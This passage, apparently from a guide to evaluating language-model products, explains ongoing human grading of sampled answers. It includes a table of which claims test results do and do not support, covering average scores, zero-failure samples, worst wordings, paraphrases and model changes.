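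Complaints and retries don't reveal wrong answers that customers believe. The company should also have people grade a random sample of answers each week, with extra samples from groups whose phrasing was rare in the original test. It can add confirmed failures to the fixed test set and to the pool of examples used to find similar requests. If the failures cluster in a few topics, the company could pay for voting over several wordings on those topics alone.

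### What a deployer can claim

To report test results honestly, a deployer should state the model version, the date, the source of the requests and wordings, and how often the marker's judgments matched people's. For some typical results, the table gives the strongest claim they support and a tempting claim they don't.

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% average in the wide split above | Success on requests and wordings like these is 80%, give or take 1.8 points | Every customer has an 80% chance of a good answer |
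| No failures in 59 independently drawn wordings of one request, run once each | With 95% confidence, at most 5% of answers to such wordings fail | The request works however a customer phrases it |
| The lowest-scoring wording of one request got 13 of its 20 runs right (65%) in the deep split | That wording did badly in 20 runs and needs a retest | The product's worst-case score is 65% |
| Four paraphrases all cleared the threshold | The model passed under these four wordings | The model is robust to rewording |
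| The prompt passed on the previous model | The product worked with that model on that date | The product works now |

A company that tried many system prompts should disclose how many it tried and report the chosen prompt's score on requests that weren't used to select it.
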